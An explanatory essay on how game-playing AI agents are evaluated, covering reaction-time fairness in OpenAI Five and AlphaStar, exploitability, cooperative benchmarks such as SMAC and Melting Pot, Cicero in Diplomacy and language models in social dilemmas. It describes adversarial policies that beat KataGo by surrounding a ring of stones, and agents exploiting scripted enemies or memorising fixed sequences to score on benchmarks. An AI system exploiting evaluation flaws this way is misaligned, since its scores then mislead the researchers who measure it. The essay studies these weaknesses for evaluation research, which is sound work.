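Capture the flag, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar became famous because their agents beat strong human players. Those victories can be misleading. The agents may have had quicker reactions or better information than their opponents, or played an easier version of the game than usual. Most opponents were also facing the agents for the first time, so they had little chance to find a weakness and exploit it repeatedly.

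| | Capture the flag | OpenAI Five | AlphaStar on Battle.net |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent receives | A small picture of the screen | Game data | Game data, with some details only inside a camera view |
| Average delay | 258 ms from seeing an opponent to trying a tag (people: 559 ms) | 217 ms (people: about 250 ms) | 110 ms, plus an average of 370 ms between observations |
| How often it acts | 15 times a second | 7.5 times a second | At most 22 different actions in five seconds |
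| Restrictions on the game | One mode of Quake III | 17 of 117 heroes, no items that control several units | Four of the seven maps then in use |

### Reactions and aim

Berner and colleagues compare OpenAI Five's reaction time of 217 milliseconds with a typical human visual reaction time of 250 milliseconds, because reliable figures for Dota 2 professionals are hard to find. The human figure is roughly the time people need to respond to a simple signal they are waiting for. A player in the middle of a fight also has to recognise what has happened, choose a response and move the mouse to the right target, which takes longer. OpenAI Five's reaction time does not depend on what is happening in the game.

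In capture the flag, Jaderberg and colleagues measured the time between an opponent coming into view and a player trying to tag that opponent. People took more than twice as long as the agents, and the gap was wider for successful tags, which took people 627 milliseconds and agents 233. These times include turning to aim as well as reacting. The agents were also more accurate, with 80 per cent of their tags hitting, compared with 48 per cent of people's.

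People had some advantages too. They saw a sharper picture, which updated 60 times a second, and could aim more precisely. This probably explains why they were better at long range. About 17 per cent of their tags were from more than five map units away, compared with 0.5 per cent of the agents' tags.

To test how much accuracy mattered, the researchers made the agents miss more often, without retraining them, and had them play against scripted bots of medium skill. The agents won less often as their accuracy fell. At about human accuracy, they still won more often than people did against the same bots, but their average lead in flags was similar to people's. Better aim therefore seems to account for a good part of the agents' margin, but not all of it.

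Slower tagging had less effect. The agents' win rate against the bots did not change until their average time for a successful tag reached 448 milliseconds, when the win rate fell to 85 per cent. The human average was much slower, at 627 milliseconds. An agent can also lose some of its skill and still beat medium-strength bots nearly every time, so the same delay might have mattered more against good human players.

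Strong human players did not respond significantly faster than average ones, so their advantage probably did not come from speed. This gives some support to the view that the game rewards more than quick reactions.

DeepMind also tried training agents with slower reactions from the start. The team added a delay of 267 milliseconds, which Jaderberg called comparable to human gamers, according to a New Scientist report reproduced by Paris-Saclay, a French university. In their 2019 announcement, Jaderberg and colleagues wrote that agents trained with human-like reaction times still performed very well. This result answers the objection better than the test with bots, because the agents could learn to play with the delay. But it doesn't cover the agents measured in 2018, which responded in 258 milliseconds on average and so cannot have had the 267-millisecond delay.

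### Game data and a smaller game

OpenAI Five received data directly from the game instead of reading the screen. At every step it got the position and health of up to 189 units, each unit's health over the previous 16 steps, and the time until each hero's abilities were ready again. Berner and colleagues took care to include only information that a human player could obtain. But a person has to click on units and open menus to get much of it, while the agent received everything at once, 7.5 times a second.

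OpenAI said it did this because it wanted to study strategy and planning rather than vision, and because drawing every frame of every training game would have multiplied the computation needed. Its researchers did not believe the difference significantly biased the comparison with people.

The first reason is fair for a research project, but it doesn't make the contest equal. Observers noticed that OpenAI Five was unusually good at judging when a hero low on health could risk an attack. Exact figures for everyone's health, damage and remaining delays must help with that judgement. OpenAI did not train a comparable agent that had to look things up, so its belief that the advantage was small remains untested.

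The restriction to 17 heroes also made it possible to evaluate every pair of teams before a match. Dota 2 teams take turns choosing heroes before they play, and choosing well is an important skill. With 17 heroes there are 4,900,896 possible pairs of teams. OpenAI had the network estimate its chance of winning with each pair in advance, and a program then made the choice that left the opponents with the weakest best reply. With all 117 heroes there would be about 22 quadrillion pairs, far too many to evaluate this way.

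Early in hero selection for the first game against OG, the program estimated OpenAI Five's chance of winning at 52.8 per cent. The estimate rose to 65.1 per cent after OG's first choice, and rose further with OG's next two. These estimates came from a network trained only on its own style of play, so OG may have had good reasons for its choices. If the estimates were right, though, OpenAI Five had a considerable advantage before play began. OG had built its expertise on the full game but was choosing from a pool of heroes that OpenAI had selected.

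During play, hand-written rules also determined which items heroes bought and carried, the order in which heroes improved their abilities, and what the courier did. Berner and colleagues expected the agent to do better if it learned these things itself, but said they had stopped replacing the rules because the system was already superhuman. If they are right, the rules made the victory over OG harder. The rules still limit what the victory shows about learning, because people had already solved part of the problem.

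### AlphaStar's limits

Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that there is no universally accepted standard of fairness for real-time matches between people and computers. They worked out AlphaStar's limits with professional players and Blizzard, and kept the full rules of StarCraft II. Earlier StarCraft bots often relied on seeing the whole map at once or on taking tens of thousands of actions a minute.

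AlphaStar had to move a camera around the map, as a person does. Some details of enemy units were hidden outside the camera view, and certain actions were possible only within that view. The imitation networks won 96 per cent of their games against Blizzard's Elite bot without this restriction and 87 per cent with it. AlphaStar could still select its own units anywhere on the map. It also received some facts that people have to remember or infer, such as how soon a visible enemy unit could fire again.

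AlphaStar set in advance when it would next observe the game. The wait averaged 370 milliseconds and processing took another 110, so an event just after an observation would typically go unanswered for about 480 milliseconds. Sometimes AlphaStar set a wait of several seconds.

AlphaStar also took no more actions a minute than its human opponents on Battle.net. It averaged 200 to 259, depending on its race, while they averaged 234 to 317. But people waste some of their actions by clicking repeatedly, while a computer can carry out a different, exact action at every step. AlphaStar was limited to 22 actions every five seconds, so it could in principle have used them all in one crucial second of a battle.

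In one AlphaStar experiment, agents trained with a tighter limit on actions became weaker, as one would expect, but so did agents trained with a looser limit. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agents spent their training on refining control of individual units and learned fewer strategies.

This result does not show that speed is useless in StarCraft. Each agent trained with its own limit, in runs much shorter than the main one, so the experiment measured how speed affects learning. To measure how speed affects play, the researchers could have changed the finished AlphaStar's limit before it played people. They did something similar with the imitation network, which played about as well with AlphaStar's limit as without one. But that network was trained to imitate people, and nothing in its training rewarded acting faster than they do.

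Dario Wünsch, a professional who plays as TLO, wrote that AlphaStar had excellent control but did not feel superhuman, and that playing it felt "very fair". When he attacked in several places, it sometimes missed things. His opinion is informed but not independent, since he was on the team and co-wrote the paper.

Of the three systems, AlphaStar on Battle.net provides the fairest comparison with people in a commercial game. OpenAI Five beat better players, but it played a restricted version of Dota 2 and had easier access to information.

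### Average opponents and determined ones

Even a perfectly fair contest would leave the second problem. When an agent π plays many different opponents σ, its win rate is an estimate of

average result = E_σ[ P(π beats σ) ]

Someone who studies the agent is looking for the one opponent, or the one strategy, that gives

worst result = min_σ P(π beats σ)

An agent's average result can be much better than its worst result. If one opponent in 100 knows a strategy that always beats the agent, and the agent always beats the other 99, its average result is 99 per cent and its worst is zero. The lower the worst result, the more exploitable the agent is. A test can only show that the worst result is at least as bad as the worst one found so far, so it matters how hard the opponents have looked for weaknesses.

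Jaderberg and colleagues tested their agents more thoroughly than most researchers by asking two professional games testers to play as a team against two FTW agents. Unlike the people in the main tournament, the testers could talk to each other and play against the same opponents for as long as they liked.

The human players began on a single complex map that the agents had not trained on. They played exploratory games, worked out which routes the agents preferred and mapped them. Then they coordinated their attacks to avoid those routes. After six hours, they were winning consistently.

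The researchers then changed the map for every game, as in training, and the testers no longer found a strategy that worked reliably. They won 25 per cent of these games and drew 6.3 per cent. The main text of the paper mentions only this result and says that the testers had practised for twelve hours. The testers' consistent victories on the fixed map appear in the supplement.

A win rate of 25 per cent is still much better than in the main tournament, where no team of two people beat two agents. The testers were professionals, could communicate and had far more practice, so it is unclear which of these made the difference. The sample was also probably small, because the percentages would fit just 16 games, with four wins and one draw.

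The fixed-map result is more relevant to commercial games, because Dota 2 is always played on the same map and StarCraft II players practise on a small set of maps. The agents' habits did not change while the testers were learning them, so every discovery stayed useful. Constantly changing the map made some of that knowledge useless, which protected the agents even though they were no harder to predict.

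### MaNa's win and the anonymous games

An early version of AlphaStar played its first matches against professionals in December 2018, and DeepMind showed them to the public the following month. It won all five games against TLO and all five against Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa. The conditions were much easier for it than those on Battle.net. It could see beyond a limited camera view and act more often, and every game was Protoss against Protoss on a single map, although TLO normally played a different race.

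MaNa then won a further game against a prototype that did have to use a camera. That single win does not show that he had learned how to beat AlphaStar, or that AlphaStar had depended on seeing more than he could. The prototype was a different agent, and MaNa had gained experience at the same time as AlphaStar was given the new restriction, so the result cannot separate the effects of these changes. A strong professional may also win a single game against a stronger opponent.

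Conditions on Battle.net were fairer, but Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the anonymous games there did not test AlphaStar against repeated play. The researchers deliberately kept its identity secret. In the middle stage of the evaluation, they stopped after 50 of the planned 60 games with one version because its anonymity had been compromised, although its rating was still rising. For the final stage, they spread the games across several accounts to make AlphaStar harder to identify.

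This was reasonable for measuring skill, because a rating means little if some opponents have prepared specially and others have not. But unlike AlphaStar, Grandmaster players have to hold their rank against rivals who watch their recorded games and plan for them.

### The OpenAI Five Arena

Berner and colleagues wrote that beating OG did not prove that OpenAI Five could handle everything the human community might try. OpenAI therefore invited the public to look for weaknesses by playing against the system in an online event called the Arena, from 18 to 21 April 2019.

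OpenAI Five played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and lost 42. Its published win rate of 99.4 per cent includes every abandoned game as a win, and people abandoned 3,140 games, sometimes immediately after the heroes had been chosen. Excluding those games, more than two-fifths of the total, lowers the win rate only slightly, to about 99.0 per cent (4,075 of 4,117).

The average is a much weaker measure of how exploitable the system was, because each team played only 2.3 games on average and the event lasted four days, so most players had hardly any time to learn. Only 29 teams won a game.

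One team won ten games in a row against OpenAI Five by split-pushing, a strategy in which heroes spread out to attack buildings in different lanes and retreat when the enemy comes in force. A team that responds with all five heroes can defend only one place at a time. Split-pushing also avoided the large group battles on which OpenAI Five relied heavily.

Luck is a poor explanation for that run. A team with an even chance in each game would win ten in a row only once in 1,024 tries, and the typical team's chance of winning a single game was about one in 100. This team must have found something that worked, at least for as long as it kept playing. Its ten wins make up about a quarter of OpenAI Five's losses. The other 28 successful teams shared at most 32 wins, so at least 24 of them won only once.

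Self-play had left this gap even after ten months of training. Split-pushing is a familiar strategy among human players, but OpenAI Five practised only against versions of itself and would have met few opponents that did it well. DeepMind designed AlphaStar's league to find such gaps.

### What happened to the Go programs

Go shows the difference between playing strength and resistance to attack more clearly than any of these games. Reaction time doesn't matter, both players see the whole board, and the best programs are clearly stronger than people. One of these programs is KataGo, which is free and learned mainly through self-play.

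Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary solely to beat the Go program KataGo, which they kept fixed during the training. AlphaStar's main exploiters were trained in a similar way, but against opponents that were also learning. The adversary won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at settings that made KataGo superhuman.

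The attacking program beat KataGo without playing Go well. It let KataGo build a group of stones in a ring, then gradually surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo treated the group as safe until it was too late to save it, and lost a large part of the board. People could learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo, without computer help during play.

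In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. First, they trained KataGo on positions that people had constructed to illustrate the attack. Second, they repeatedly trained KataGo against an adversary, then trained a new adversary against the improved KataGo. Third, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, in case the weakness came from the network's design.

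Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none held against a new adversary trained to beat the defended program. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were further variations on surrounding a ring of stones, so the programs had learned to recognise particular examples of the attack but not the general pattern.

The alternating defence is the closest to league training, so its failure suggests that league training may also have limits. The comparison is imperfect, because the Go adversaries could play unlimited training games against a fixed program and consult its network as they chose their moves. No human player had such access to OpenAI Five or AlphaStar. However, the split-pushing team and the two games testers needed only a few days or hours of ordinary play, so perhaps finding these agents' weaknesses did not require such a thorough search.

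A Go professional has since beaten KataGo in a series, but with a two-stone handicap in his favor. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player in the world, lost the first of three games in Seoul and won the other two. He began each game with two of his own stones on the board, a detail that PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, leaves out.

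That is a large advantage. According to a Chinese news report, 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), Shin started the third game 18.5 points ahead, with an estimated 99 per cent chance of winning. He won by 11.5 points, so KataGo made up 7. He won the second game by 4.5 points, so KataGo made up about 14. A player who starts so far ahead can afford to give up points for safety, so these figures don't predict the result of an even game, but they also aren't evidence that he would have won one.

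The time limits also favoured him. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), an article from a Guangzhou newspaper, reports that Shin had five hours for each game, followed by 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop calculating while he was thinking.

The victory was still an accomplishment, because KataGo had won the great majority of its two-stone games against professionals and few people in the Go world expected Shin to win the series. In the South Korean news report *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, 천 (2026) describes him as the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, but makes clear that he had two stones.

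Shin won by protecting his lead. He avoided complicated fights and, in the second game, chose an opening that settled a large part of the board early, which left KataGo less room to catch up. He played well under favourable conditions and did not rely on a flaw in the program. Pelrine, a far weaker player, had needed no handicap because he knew of a flaw he could exploit.

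## Which kinds of cooperation do these games test, and which do they leave out?

Even a fair victory is weak evidence that a team's members coordinated. They may have won because each was a strong player, because they all had the same information, or because they were copies of one network.

*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) shows that agents can score well without observing anything, even in a game that seems to test how well they understand their partners. In its Prediction Game, four agents each choose an action at every step, guess what the others will choose, and share a reward for correct guesses. Agents that observed nothing, not even their own past actions, scored about 9 points, compared with 9.6 to 10 for agents that could see. The blind agents could do this by settling into habits that the others learned to expect.

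When the researchers replaced two of the four agents with programs that followed fixed rules, the average score fell below 5 for both blind and sighted agents. They then trained new agents with two partners that repeated a cycle of actions from a random starting point. Agents with a memory learned to watch and predict these partners, while blind agents could not. The networks were already able to learn about their partners, but the original game did not require it.

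### Who the teammates are

What a good result can show depends on who the agent's teammates were:

| Teammates | Where researchers tested this | What success could show |
|---|---|---|
| None, because one controller runs the whole side | AlphaStar | The controller can manage many units at once |
| Copies of the same policy | OpenAI Five, most hide-and-seek agents, Hanabi self-play | Copies can fit their actions together |
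| Different networks that trained together | Capture the flag | Agents can play in changing teams |
| Unfamiliar partners | Hanabi cross-play; capture the flag, Dota 2 and Hanabi with people | Agents can play with partners they have never met |

Hanabi appears twice because it can be an easy or a hard test of cooperation. OpenAI Five's heroes also had the advantage of nearly identical inputs. Even success with unfamiliar partners may come from individual skill, as it could have when capture the flag agents played on teams with people. Researchers therefore need to measure how teammates affect each other as well as how often they win.

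### Measuring coordination

One way to do this is to change something about a teammate and see whether the agent responds, as Liu and colleagues did with their simulated footballers. Another is to look for statistical links between teammates' actions. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, did this for 37 scenarios from popular benchmarks, including Hanabi and Overcooked. Their measures are based on mutual information:

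I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. If an agent is equally likely to go left or right, its move has one bit of uncertainty. The mutual information between that move and its teammate's last move is one bit if the teammate's move always reveals which way the agent will go, and zero if it reveals nothing.

The researchers asked whether two agents' simultaneous actions were linked beyond what their current observations explained. They also asked whether one agent's past helped predict another's next action, beyond what could be predicted from the second agent's own past. They counted a link only if it was stronger than in shuffled versions of the same games. They found simultaneous links in 24 of the 37 scenarios and links over time in 30.

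These links can arise without coordination. Two soldiers who see the same enemy may both retreat without attending to each other, and if one sees it slightly earlier, its retreat will predict the other's. Tessera and colleagues acknowledge that their measures detect statistical dependence, not causes. Changing a teammate's behaviour therefore gives better evidence of coordination, though it takes more work.

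They also compared agents with and without memory. Memory significantly improved scores in only 16 scenarios, and Hanabi was not one of them. Hanabi agents already receive a summary of what past hints have revealed, which may explain why memory didn't significantly help in a game about interpreting hints. The researchers tested only two standard algorithms, which made little use of memory in Hanabi, so a better algorithm might still benefit from it.

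### The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) tests teamwork in StarCraft II by giving every unit its own agent, whereas AlphaStar directed its whole army with one policy. The challenge, known as SMAC, leaves out the economy and consists of 14 battles against scripted units. Each agent can see only within nine map units and attack only within six. As in hide-and-seek, information about the whole battlefield is available only during training.

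The agents share a reward for damaging and killing enemies and for winning. They have to learn techniques that human players practise, such as concentrating their fire on one enemy at a time. In one battle, three long-range Stalkers face five close-range Zealots and have to keep retreating and shooting, a technique called kiting.

SMAC became perhaps the most popular benchmark for cooperative agents, and by 2022 the best algorithms won almost every battle. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, then trained agents that could not see friends or enemies and knew only which unit they were and how many steps had passed. These agents did as well as agents with normal observations in several battles, and they failed to learn a good policy in only four battles.

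They could do this because the same units started in the same places every time and the enemy followed the same orders. If nothing in a battle is random, some fixed sequence of actions must be as good as any other policy, and the agents can memorise it. Finding that sequence is difficult, but carrying it out doesn't require responding to a teammate or an enemy.

Ellis and colleagues fixed this in SMACv2 by randomising unit types and starting positions, and by giving different units different sight and attack ranges. Agents that observed only the current timestep could no longer learn a good policy in any of the new battles. Leading algorithms won roughly half of the battles between equal armies, and very few when 20 units faced 23.

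The researchers also wanted agents to need one another's information. In the original battles, agents could see so far that teammates mostly knew the same things. In a harder version of SMACv2, therefore, only the first agent to spot an enemy is sure of seeing it from then on, and each teammate sees that enemy with probability p. The algorithms came close to solving some of these battles at p = 1 but did badly at p = 0, where only the first agent can see the enemy. Agents have no communication channel in these battles, so they can tell teammates about a hidden enemy only through their behaviour.

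### What SMACv2 did not fix

Tessera and colleagues question whether SMACv2, the main redesign of SMAC, made private information more important. They tested whether one agent's information helped to predict a teammate's action better than the teammate's own information alone. It did in six of nine maps modelled on the original SMAC and in two of three modelled on SMACv2, the same proportion.

Three maps are too few to settle the question, and the measure is hard to interpret. An agent's action depends only on its own observations and memory, plus chance. Once these are fully accounted for, a teammate's knowledge should tell us nothing more about the action, so a positive result may come from approximations in the calculation. Still, the measure does seem to be related to hidden information. It was positive in one of five layouts of the original Overcooked, where both cooks see everything,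 and in nine of 11 layouts of OvercookedV2, a 2025 revision that hides some information from each cook.

The enemy's simple behaviour is a clearer weakness. Samvelyan and colleagues described the enemy as StarCraft's built-in AI, but when Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023), in *SMAClite*, removed that AI from three of the original battles, the enemy units behaved exactly as before. Their only order was to march towards a set point and attack anything they met on the way.

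*SMAC-Hard* (Deng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes how agents exploit this. In one battle, they hide until some of the enemies have reached their destination and stopped, then pick them off one at a time. The researchers also wrote two slightly different enemy scripts for a battle of 10 marines against 11. Two standard algorithms won nearly every battle when trained against either script alone. When the game chose between the scripts at random, they won only 37 and 39 per cent of battles after the same amount of training.

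Deng and colleagues then took agents trained on the original SMAC and tested them against new scripts. In 12 of the 23 battles, none of the four algorithms ever won. The agents did much better where three Stalkers faced four or five Zealots. Three of the algorithms won 45 to 86 per cent of these battles, probably because only careful kiting had worked in training, and kiting also works against other scripts.

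SMACv2 has the same weakness. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that it varies the battle but not the enemy's behaviour, and proposes a test that keeps the battle fixed and varies the enemy's behaviour instead. But varying the enemy still doesn't test cooperation with unfamiliar teammates. SMAC agents normally fight beside the agents they trained with, so they can rely on conventions that only they share, as self-play agents do in Hanabi.

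### What a shared goal leaves out

In every one of these team games, teammates want the same result, so the games don't test whether an agent will cooperate with a teammate when it would do better for itself by not cooperating. Game theorists call one such situation a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that each of two agents can give up 3 points to give both of them 2 points. If only one does so, it ends up with 2 − 3 = −1 and the other gets 2. If both do, each ends up with 4 − 3 = 1, and if neither does, each gets 0. Whatever the other agent does, an agent ends up with one point more if it keeps its points, although both would be better off if both gave them up than if neither did.

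If the researchers give both agents the team's total as their reward, the dilemma disappears. Each payment subtracts 3 points from that total and adds 4, so both agents learn to pay. Neither needs to predict whether the other will take advantage of it.

For the same reason, a capture-the-flag agent never has to persuade a teammate to guard the base in return for a share of the points, keep a promise it would gain by breaking, or decide whether to forgive someone who broke one. It can't practice these skills with opponents either, because the game is zero-sum and the two teams have nothing to bargain over.

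### Melting Pot: strangers with their own interests

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduces a benchmark that includes many such conflicts. Its first version has 21 small game worlds, most for about eight players, and around 85 tests. Developers may train their agents in a world as much as they like, but in most of the tests the agents meet other players that the researchers trained separately and kept out of the agents' training.

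In a world called Clean Up, players earn points by eating berries, which grow more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Any player can clean the river, but it earns nothing while doing so, and everyone else benefits. One of the unfamiliar players an agent meets cleans only when others are cleaning. An agent that has learned to leave the work to others will do badly if everyone it meets is waiting for someone else to clean.

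The main score is the average reward of the m agents under test:

score = (1/m) × (sum of the tested agents' expected rewards)

In some tests, the agents being evaluated are in the majority and have to cope with a few newcomers. In others, a few of them join an established group and have to fit in with its habits. Leibo and colleagues also fill whole games with copies of a single agent to see what happens if everyone behaves as it does. This exposes agents that do well only because someone else does a different job.

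The researchers trained selfish and "prosocial" versions of three algorithms. Selfish agents received their own rewards, while prosocial agents shared rewards equally with their group, much as OpenAI Five's heroes did late in training. In a world based on the stag hunt, a game in which players gain most by cooperating but lose out if their partner doesn't, two of the prosocial algorithms did about as well in training as their selfish versions. When these prosocial agents played with unfamiliar players, their scores fell closer to those of random play. They had learned only to cooperate, so players who did not cooperate could exploit them.

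In Clean Up, however, only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random. The selfish agents kept leaving the river for others to clean. Leibo and colleagues conclude that agents will have to learn when to be selfish and when to be generous.

Low scores can have causes other than a lack of social skill. None of the algorithms learned the cooking tasks even with their own training partners, so their scores on those tasks are little evidence of how they treat strangers. The main score also leaves out the strangers' rewards, so a group can score well by exploiting generous strangers. The researchers therefore suggest also measuring how much the strangers earn and how equally they share it. Prosocial agents usually left the strangers better off by that measure.

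*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the Melting Pot benchmark to over 50 worlds and 250 tests, in most of which the players' interests partly conflict. It also added games in which players have different roles. The original benchmark left out communication in language, which people use for most of their bargaining.

### Cicero and negotiation in Diplomacy

That kind of bargaining is central to Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players, each controlling a European power before the First World War, compete for territory. They negotiate in private, then write down their moves and reveal them simultaneously. The rules don't require them to keep their promises. Players can't share territory, but two neighbours can both gain by attacking a third, so players need allies whom they may later betray.

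In 2022, Meta introduced Cicero, a program that plays Diplomacy by combining a language model with a planning system. The planner predicts the other players' likely moves, partly from their messages, and chooses Cicero's moves. The language model then writes messages that fit the planned moves, and filters remove messages that are nonsensical or would give too much away. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of players who had played more than one game.

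These results show that an agent can play well in a game where people negotiate, but they don't show that it won by negotiating. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran two dozen more games between Cicero and people, with over 200 hours of human play in total. They converted the messages into a formal representation of their meaning to separate talk about moves from other conversation. Cicero consistently outplayed people, but the researchers attribute this to its strategy and found Cicero weak at deception and persuasion.

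An agent that is bad at deception might be a welcome partner, but one that can't persuade others to accept a fair plan lacks a useful cooperative skill. Cicero's victories could easily hide this weakness.

### Are team games the right first step?

Samvelyan and colleagues give two reasons to begin with agents that share a goal. First, the results are easier to interpret. When interests partly conflict, an agent's score depends heavily on which other agents it meets, and researchers have to decide which opponents are a fair test. Second, many practical systems have a single operator who can set one goal for all the agents, such as reducing traffic.

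The first reason is weaker than it looks, since results in SMAC depended on the enemy's script and results in Hanabi depend on the partner. The second is stronger, because a warehouse company that owns all its robots can give them one reward and train them together. The robots may not need to bargain with each other, just as the heroes in OpenAI Five did not.

The Melting Pot paper by Agapiou and colleagues argues that research limited to pure cooperation and pure competition leaves out most of social life. It also warns that researchers can mistake agents' adaptation to one another for progress.

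Samvelyan and colleagues mention coordinating self-driving cars as a problem that cooperative learning could help with, which fits a fleet run by one company. Leibo and colleagues instead imagine a manufacturer whose cars share public roads with human drivers and rival companies' cars, and which doesn't know whether its own cars will be a small minority or most of the traffic. The choice of benchmark should therefore depend on who will control the other agents.

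A harder question is whether agents can learn teamwork first and how to handle conflicting interests later. Some skills should carry over, such as predicting a partner's next move or dividing up a task. But the stag hunt results suggest that agents trained on a shared reward may also learn to cooperate unconditionally, making them easy to exploit. Team games are a reasonable first step if researchers test for this before placing the agents with unfamiliar ones. However, a team's victory doesn't show that its members could work with agents that have goals of their own.

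### Language models in social dilemmas

Most of the newest tests of mixed motives use language models, which can play many games without special training. *M3-BENCH* (2026), for example, evaluates the models' social behaviour during play as well as the results.

A high rate of cooperation in these tests can be as hard to interpret as a high win rate in team games. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds of a prisoner's dilemma the models could see. When the models answered without reasoning first, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 per cent of the time when it could see one past round, but only 25 per cent when it could see 80. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-12B almost always cooperated, however many rounds they could see, but this doesn't show whether they would stop cooperating with someone who took advantage of them.

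*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tests this more directly with a collective-risk dilemma, in which members of a group can give up some of their money to prevent a loss for everyone. The models played with scripted partners whose behaviour made every contribution a waste. The best response was to contribute nothing, but no model did. Two kept contributing even after the outcome was settled. These contributions would have counted as cooperation in an ordinary test, although they helped nobody.

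Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoopEval* that recent models consistently chose not to cooperate in social dilemmas played only once. *CoopEval* also compares four ways to make cooperation worthwhile: repeating the game, giving players reputations, letting a third party decide for the players, and letting players sign contracts that require payments depending on what happens.

Contracts and third-party mediation worked best with capable models. A contract can help if, for instance, the two agents in the earlier example agree that one that doesn't pay its 3 points must give 2 points to one that does. If the other agent pays, paying earns 1 and refusing earns 2 − 2 = 0. If the other refuses, paying earns −1 + 2 = 1 and refusing earns 0. Paying is better in both cases, so neither agent has to trust the other, but something has to enforce the contract. When the game is repeated,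 by contrast, players cooperate in the hope that their partner will return the favour. Tewolde and colleagues found that this cooperation declined drastically when the partners varied.

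## What does dependence on a commercial game cost the research?

The Melting Pot researchers wrote their own game worlds, so they could keep the rules fixed for as long as they liked. OpenAI and DeepMind had much less control over Dota 2 and StarCraft II, which belong to Valve and Blizzard. They had to follow the publishers' updates, work through the publishers' interfaces, and run huge numbers of copies of programs made for human players.

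### Updates during the experiment

OpenAI moved its Dota 2 agent to three major new versions of the game during training, because professionals play the latest one. Berner and colleagues switched training to version 7.19 five days before OpenAI Five's first match at The International in 2018, and to version 7.21 eight days before the match with OG. Both versions added items and abilities. The team could keep up only because a technique it called surgery let it transfer the trained network to each new version.

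The updates make the match record harder to interpret. Between August 2018 and April 2019, OpenAI Five played strong teams in five versions of the game. SG Esports played two games in version 7.19 and two in version 7.20 on the same day.

Game updates also bias the ratings. Berner and colleagues rated all their saved agents in the final version of the game. They updated the older agents' code so it would run, but those agents had never practised with the newer heroes, items and actions. This made them look weaker than they had been in the version they trained on, so the rating curve exaggerates the later progress. The researchers think this partly explains a bend in the curve around the time they introduced version 7.20 and let the agents buy back dead heroes.

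StarCraft II also changed before AlphaStar was tested. Blizzard changed the set of maps on Battle.net a few weeks before the tests, and Vinyals and colleagues tested AlphaStar on the four maps that remained instead of retraining it. The human games AlphaStar had learned to imitate came from versions 4.8.2 to 4.8.6, but the tests used version 4.9.3. Nobody measured how much either change affected the results.

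A game update could also be a useful test of how well an agent copes with change, since the game's developers did not design the update with the agent in mind. Researchers would need to rate the same agent before and after the update, without further training in between.

### Getting access to the games

Valve provides an interface for writing Dota 2 bots in the Lua programming language. A script can read what its side can see and give orders to its heroes. OpenAI needed to do this from other machines, across many thousands of games, so its engineers used a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program, to load a helper program into Dota 2. The helper received each action over the network and passed it to the Lua script, which sent back the next observation. The game paused whenever an action was late.

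Collecting the observations in Lua was somewhat slow, so Valve worked with OpenAI to add a method that gathered everything at once. A group without Valve's help might have to use the slower method. Using the official interface also evidently did not guarantee that the agent had only fair information. The interface hides whatever is in the fog of war, but OpenAI's list of changes for 18 August 2018 includes the removal of "cheating" observations.

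The game itself was also slow. OpenAI ran its training games at about half normal speed because each machine could then run slightly more than twice as many at once. At that speed, playing 180 years of Dota 2 in a day requires about 131,000 simultaneous games. AlphaStar's league ran 192,000 games at once on the equivalent of about 50,000 processor cores, plus the specialised chips that ran and trained its networks.

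Blizzard did more than Valve to open its game to researchers in general. Blizzard's *The StarCraft II API Has Arrived* announced an interface for programs, a Linux version and packs of anonymised human games. But users must accept an AI and Machine Learning License before they can open the Linux version, maps or replays offered on Blizzard's *s2client-proto* page. They accept it by typing the files' password, "iagreetotheeula".

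Replays also depend on the game version. A researcher has to play a replay back in StarCraft II to recover what a player could see. According to the instructions for DeepMind's *StarCraft II Learning Environment*, a replay from version 3.16 will fail in version 3.16.1, so anyone who wants to use old human games also needs the old versions of the program. Blizzard told researchers to expect delays in new replay packs after an update, since updates can change the format.

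### The cost of one training run

OpenAI measured its training in petaflop/s-days, each the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ calculations a second for a day. In an online discussion, gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, quoted OpenAI estimates of 8 petaflop/s-days for an early agent that played one-on-one games and 190 for the team that played in August 2018. By the match with OG, OpenAI Five had used about 770.

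That figure covers only optimisation, the calculations that update the network, which accounted for roughly 30 per cent of OpenAI's cost. Another 30 per cent went on the graphics processors that chose the agents' actions, 30 per cent on the ordinary processors that ran the games, and 10 per cent on everything else. The 770 figure also excludes failed experiments and any training before the last complete restart.

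Because of the cost, OpenAI trained the full system only once, followed by the smaller Rerun. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that they settled many details, "even some large ones", for historical reasons or after preliminary tests. In their small-scale experiments, four identical runs typically differed by about 2 TrueSkill points, enough for the stronger run to beat the weaker in roughly 58 per cent of games. They could not afford to repeat all their other experiments, so small differences between versions may be due to chance.

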